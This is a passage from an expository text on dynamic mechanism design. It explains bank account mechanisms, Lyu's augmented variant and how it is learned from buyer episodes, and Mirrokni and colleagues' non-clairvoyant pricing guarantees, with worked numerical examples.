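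These results assume that values are independent across periods. If the second value depends on the first, Papadimitriou and colleagues show that finding the best mechanism without randomisation is NP-hard even for one buyer and two items, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method. The mechanism must set a price for today and a price for tomorrow for each possible first value, and these choices interact because a buyer can always claim the prices meant for another value.

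The proof turns a well-known hard problem into a pricing problem. The hard problem is to find the largest set of points in a network with no two directly connected. Each point becomes a possible first-day value, for which the seller can use either of two pairs of prices, one more profitable than the other. The second-day values are chosen so that she can't use the more profitable pair for two connected points, because one of the two buyers would then lie. To earn as much as possible, she has to find the largest set of points with no two connected.

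If the seller can randomise, the problem becomes easy again. She can choose the probability of each price with a linear program, because revenue and the incentive constraints are linear in these probabilities. This works for any number of days and a fixed number of independent buyers. But if she can't commit to tomorrow's prices, the best mechanism can require several rounds of messages on the first day.

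### When past sales change later values

In a bank account mechanism, the distribution of a buyer's values may differ from day to day, but it can't depend on what the buyer received before. Lyu removes this restriction in his single-buyer model, where the buyer's private value depends on a public context and each allocation affects the next context.

The balance alone is then not enough to set the price, because two buyers with the same balance may need different prices. Suppose a buyer starts the day with a balance of 1. Her value today is 1 or 2 with equal chance if she received yesterday's item, but always 1 if she did not. If she received it, the seller can charge her 1 in advance and set a price of 0.5, so that she breaks even on average. If she did not, she would lose 0.5 on the same terms, and to break even after paying 1 in advance she would have to get today's item at no further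 charge.

Lyu's augmented bank account stores the balance and the previous step's context, report and allocation. The previous context and allocation determine which contexts are likely in the current step, and the previous report determined how likely the buyer was to get the item in that step. Anything earlier matters only through the balance. The seller uses this record and the current context to set the advance charge, and also uses the current report to set the price.

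The conditions for honest reporting are similar to those for an ordinary bank account. The sale at each step must be truthful for every record, and the buyer's expected gain from each later step, after the advance charge, must not depend on her earlier reports. The expectation is taken over the previous step's allocation, the current context and the current value. If a false report would make a favourable context more likely, higher advance charges offset the advantage.

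Lyu proves that an augmented bank account mechanism can earn at least as much as any other mechanism that is truthful and never leaves an honest buyer with a loss. Deng's earlier and more general method, lossless history compression, reduces the past to the smallest record that still allows an optimal mechanism. It can also handle buyers with limited budgets. But a seller can compute a nearly optimal mechanism from Lyu's narrower class in polynomial time.

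The seller again works backwards. For each context and report, she calculates the most she can still achieve as a function of two numbers, the total gain she has promised the buyer and the probability y that he gets the current item. In the older models, only the promised gain matters and revenue is a concave function of it, so the seller can approximate the curve with a manageable number of straight lines. Adding y creates products of two unknowns, which are much harder to optimise.

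Lyu solves this by showing that the function changes by at most H, the number of steps, when y goes from 0 to 1. The seller can so calculate it at a grid of values of y and ignore the small changes between grid points. With ten steps and a permitted total error of 0.1, each step may add an error of 0.005, so she needs roughly 2,000 values of y. She must also know how sales affect the context and how each context affects buyers' values.

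### Learning the law from one buyer after another

A seller who doesn't know these probabilities can learn them over many episodes. In Lyu's model, a new buyer arrives at the start of each episode, stays for H steps and leaves. No buyer can gain by misleading the seller about the future, so the seller doesn't need the buffer periods that discourage returning bidders from lying.

During the learning phase, the seller charges nothing and uses only the public context to decide who gets the item. This is another use of reward-free exploration. For each context and step, she first looks for a policy that reaches that context at that step as often as possible. She then picks among these policies at random and records what happens. She can ignore reports while she explores because, for any mechanism and any pattern of lies, some policy based only on the context reaches each context as often as the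 mechanism would under those lies.

Once the seller has enough data, she estimates the probabilities and uses them to solve the planning problem. Her estimates of a buyer's average gain will be slightly wrong, so she lets the advance charge differ from the estimate by a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. This keeps the best mechanism among those she considers. The margin applies only to the advance charge, so a buyer who ignores later steps still gains nothing by misreporting at the current one.

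Let S be the number of contexts, m the number of possible values, all between 0 and 1, and ε the chosen accuracy. With a probability as close to 1 as the seller likes, the learned mechanism earns within (H + 1)·ε of the best possible revenue if buyers are honest. Leaving out constants and logarithms, she needs at most

H⁵S²/ε² + H⁷S⁴/ε

episodes. The H⁷S⁴/ε term is the cost of finding policies that reach each context, and the other term is the cost of collecting data with them.

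With two steps, three contexts and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 320,000 episodes for a revenue error of at most 0.15. For an error of 0.015, it gives about 13.6 million. The number of buyers is polynomial in every factor, but a seller with a few thousand customers a year could not learn this way. She also earns nothing while she explores. Lyu notes that the seller could use the method for explore-then-commit, though with a looser regret bound.

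A buyer loses nothing by reporting carelessly during the learning phase, just as when a seller explores to learn VCG prices. Lyu treats this phase as truthful because no buyer can gain by lying, but the revenue guarantee depends on buyers reporting honestly.

### Weak promises in rare contexts

The learned mechanism is only approximately truthful, and it may leave some honest buyers with a loss. For a given context and step, let P be the highest probability with which any policy reaches that context at that step. A buyer who finds herself there can gain at most about

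√S · m · ε / P

by lying, however she plans her later reports. An honest buyer's total loss is at most about the sum of this expression over the contexts she passes through.

In the example with 13.6 million episodes, ε is 0.005, and if values can be only high or low, m is 2. If some policy reaches a context half the time, a buyer there can gain at most about 0.035 by lying. If no policy reaches it more than 1% of the time, the limit is about 1.7, which guarantees almost nothing because two items can't be worth more than 2 in total.

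This weakens the protection against losses more than the incentive to be honest. A buyer who decides at the outset whether to lie has at most a 1% chance of reaching such a context, so it adds little to her expected gain from lying. But ex post individual rationality is supposed to protect every buyer, and those who do reach such a context may pay too much. The seller could cap each bill at the total value reported, but the cap would change what buyers can gain by lying. Lyu leaves open whether, under further assumptions, a seller could learn a mechanism that is exactly truthful and never causes a loss.

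### Selling without a forecast

A seller can use a mechanism that doesn't depend on how values will be distributed in later periods, rather than learning those distributions. Mirrokni and colleagues call such a mechanism non-clairvoyant. Their example is an advertising platform that can predict what a given page view is worth to advertisers but not which page views will arrive. A celebrity's death or a product launch can change internet traffic within hours.

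A non-clairvoyant mechanism uses only the distributions of current and past values, and honest reporting must be the buyer's best choice whatever distributions follow. Her expected gain from later periods therefore can't depend on what she reports today. Bank account mechanisms have this property, and Mirrokni and colleagues prove that a seller can turn any truthful non-clairvoyant mechanism that never leaves the buyer with a loss into a bank account mechanism with the same revenue.

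For one buyer and any number of periods, they divide each item into three equal shares, or equivalently choose one of three rules at random:

- The seller offers one share at the best price for that period alone.
- She gives one share away and adds its value to the balance.
- For the remaining share, she charges as much in advance as the balance allows, up to its average value. She then sets a price at which the buyer breaks even on average.

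No bank account mechanism can earn more than the best separate prices plus its total advance charges. The share sold at the best separate price earns a third of what those prices would earn on whole items. The free share builds up the balance as fast as possible, so the seller can collect at least a third of the advance charges any other mechanism could. Her revenue is therefore at least a third of what the best mechanism with a perfect forecast would earn. With several buyers, a similar mechanism guarantees a fifth.

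With two periods, the best possible guarantee is half the revenue the seller could earn if she knew in advance what the second item would be worth to buyers like this one. She may earn most from the first item by charging a high price, but a low price leaves the buyer with a larger gain, which lets her charge more later without causing him an overall loss. The better choice depends on whether a valuable second item will follow, which she doesn't yet know. The mechanism that guarantees half gives away half of the first item and sells the other half at the price that would be best if the item were sold on its own.

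Such guarantees cover the worst case and can reduce revenue in ordinary ones. In the two-day example, this mechanism earns 0.5 on day one and 1.25 on day two. The total of 1.75 is 78% of the optimal 2.25 and less than the 2 that separate prices would have earned.

The seller does much better over a long series of sales if values have an upper limit and their averages never fall too close to zero. Suppose the buyer values an item at 1 or 2 with equal chance on each of 10,000 days. The seller gives away about 300 items, spread over the whole period, which adds about 450 to the buyer's balance. She charges 1.5 for nearly all the others, whatever the buyer reports. The buyer is equally likely to gain or lose 0.5 on each of these sales, which typically moves the balance by only about 50 over the whole period. The balance therefore rarely runs out, and revenue approaches 1.5 a day, the item's full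 average value. In general, the total shortfall from full average value over T periods is at most of order √(T·ln T).

These mechanisms assume that today's sale has no effect on later values, so they do not replace Lyu's. Mirrokni and colleagues intend them for periods of a few hours or a day, when an advertiser's values are fairly stable. *Non-Clairvoyant Dynamic Mechanism Design with Budget Constraints and Beyond* adds limits on buyers' spending and still guarantees a constant fraction of the optimal revenue.

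The seller must also know the distribution of today's values, which she may only be able to estimate. In *Robust Pricing in Non-Clairvoyant Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Deng, Lahaie and Mirrokni build a bank account mechanism that tolerates both errors in this estimate and strategic behaviour by the buyer. They use it in auctions where values depend on public features, and prove low regret against a constant fraction of the best dynamic mechanism's revenue. Earlier guarantees compared the seller's revenue only with that of static mechanisms. A seller who meets the new benchmark may still lose a fixed share of the optimal revenue in every round, but where linking sales multiplies revenue many times over, the remaining share can exceed the most she could earn by pricing each sale separately.
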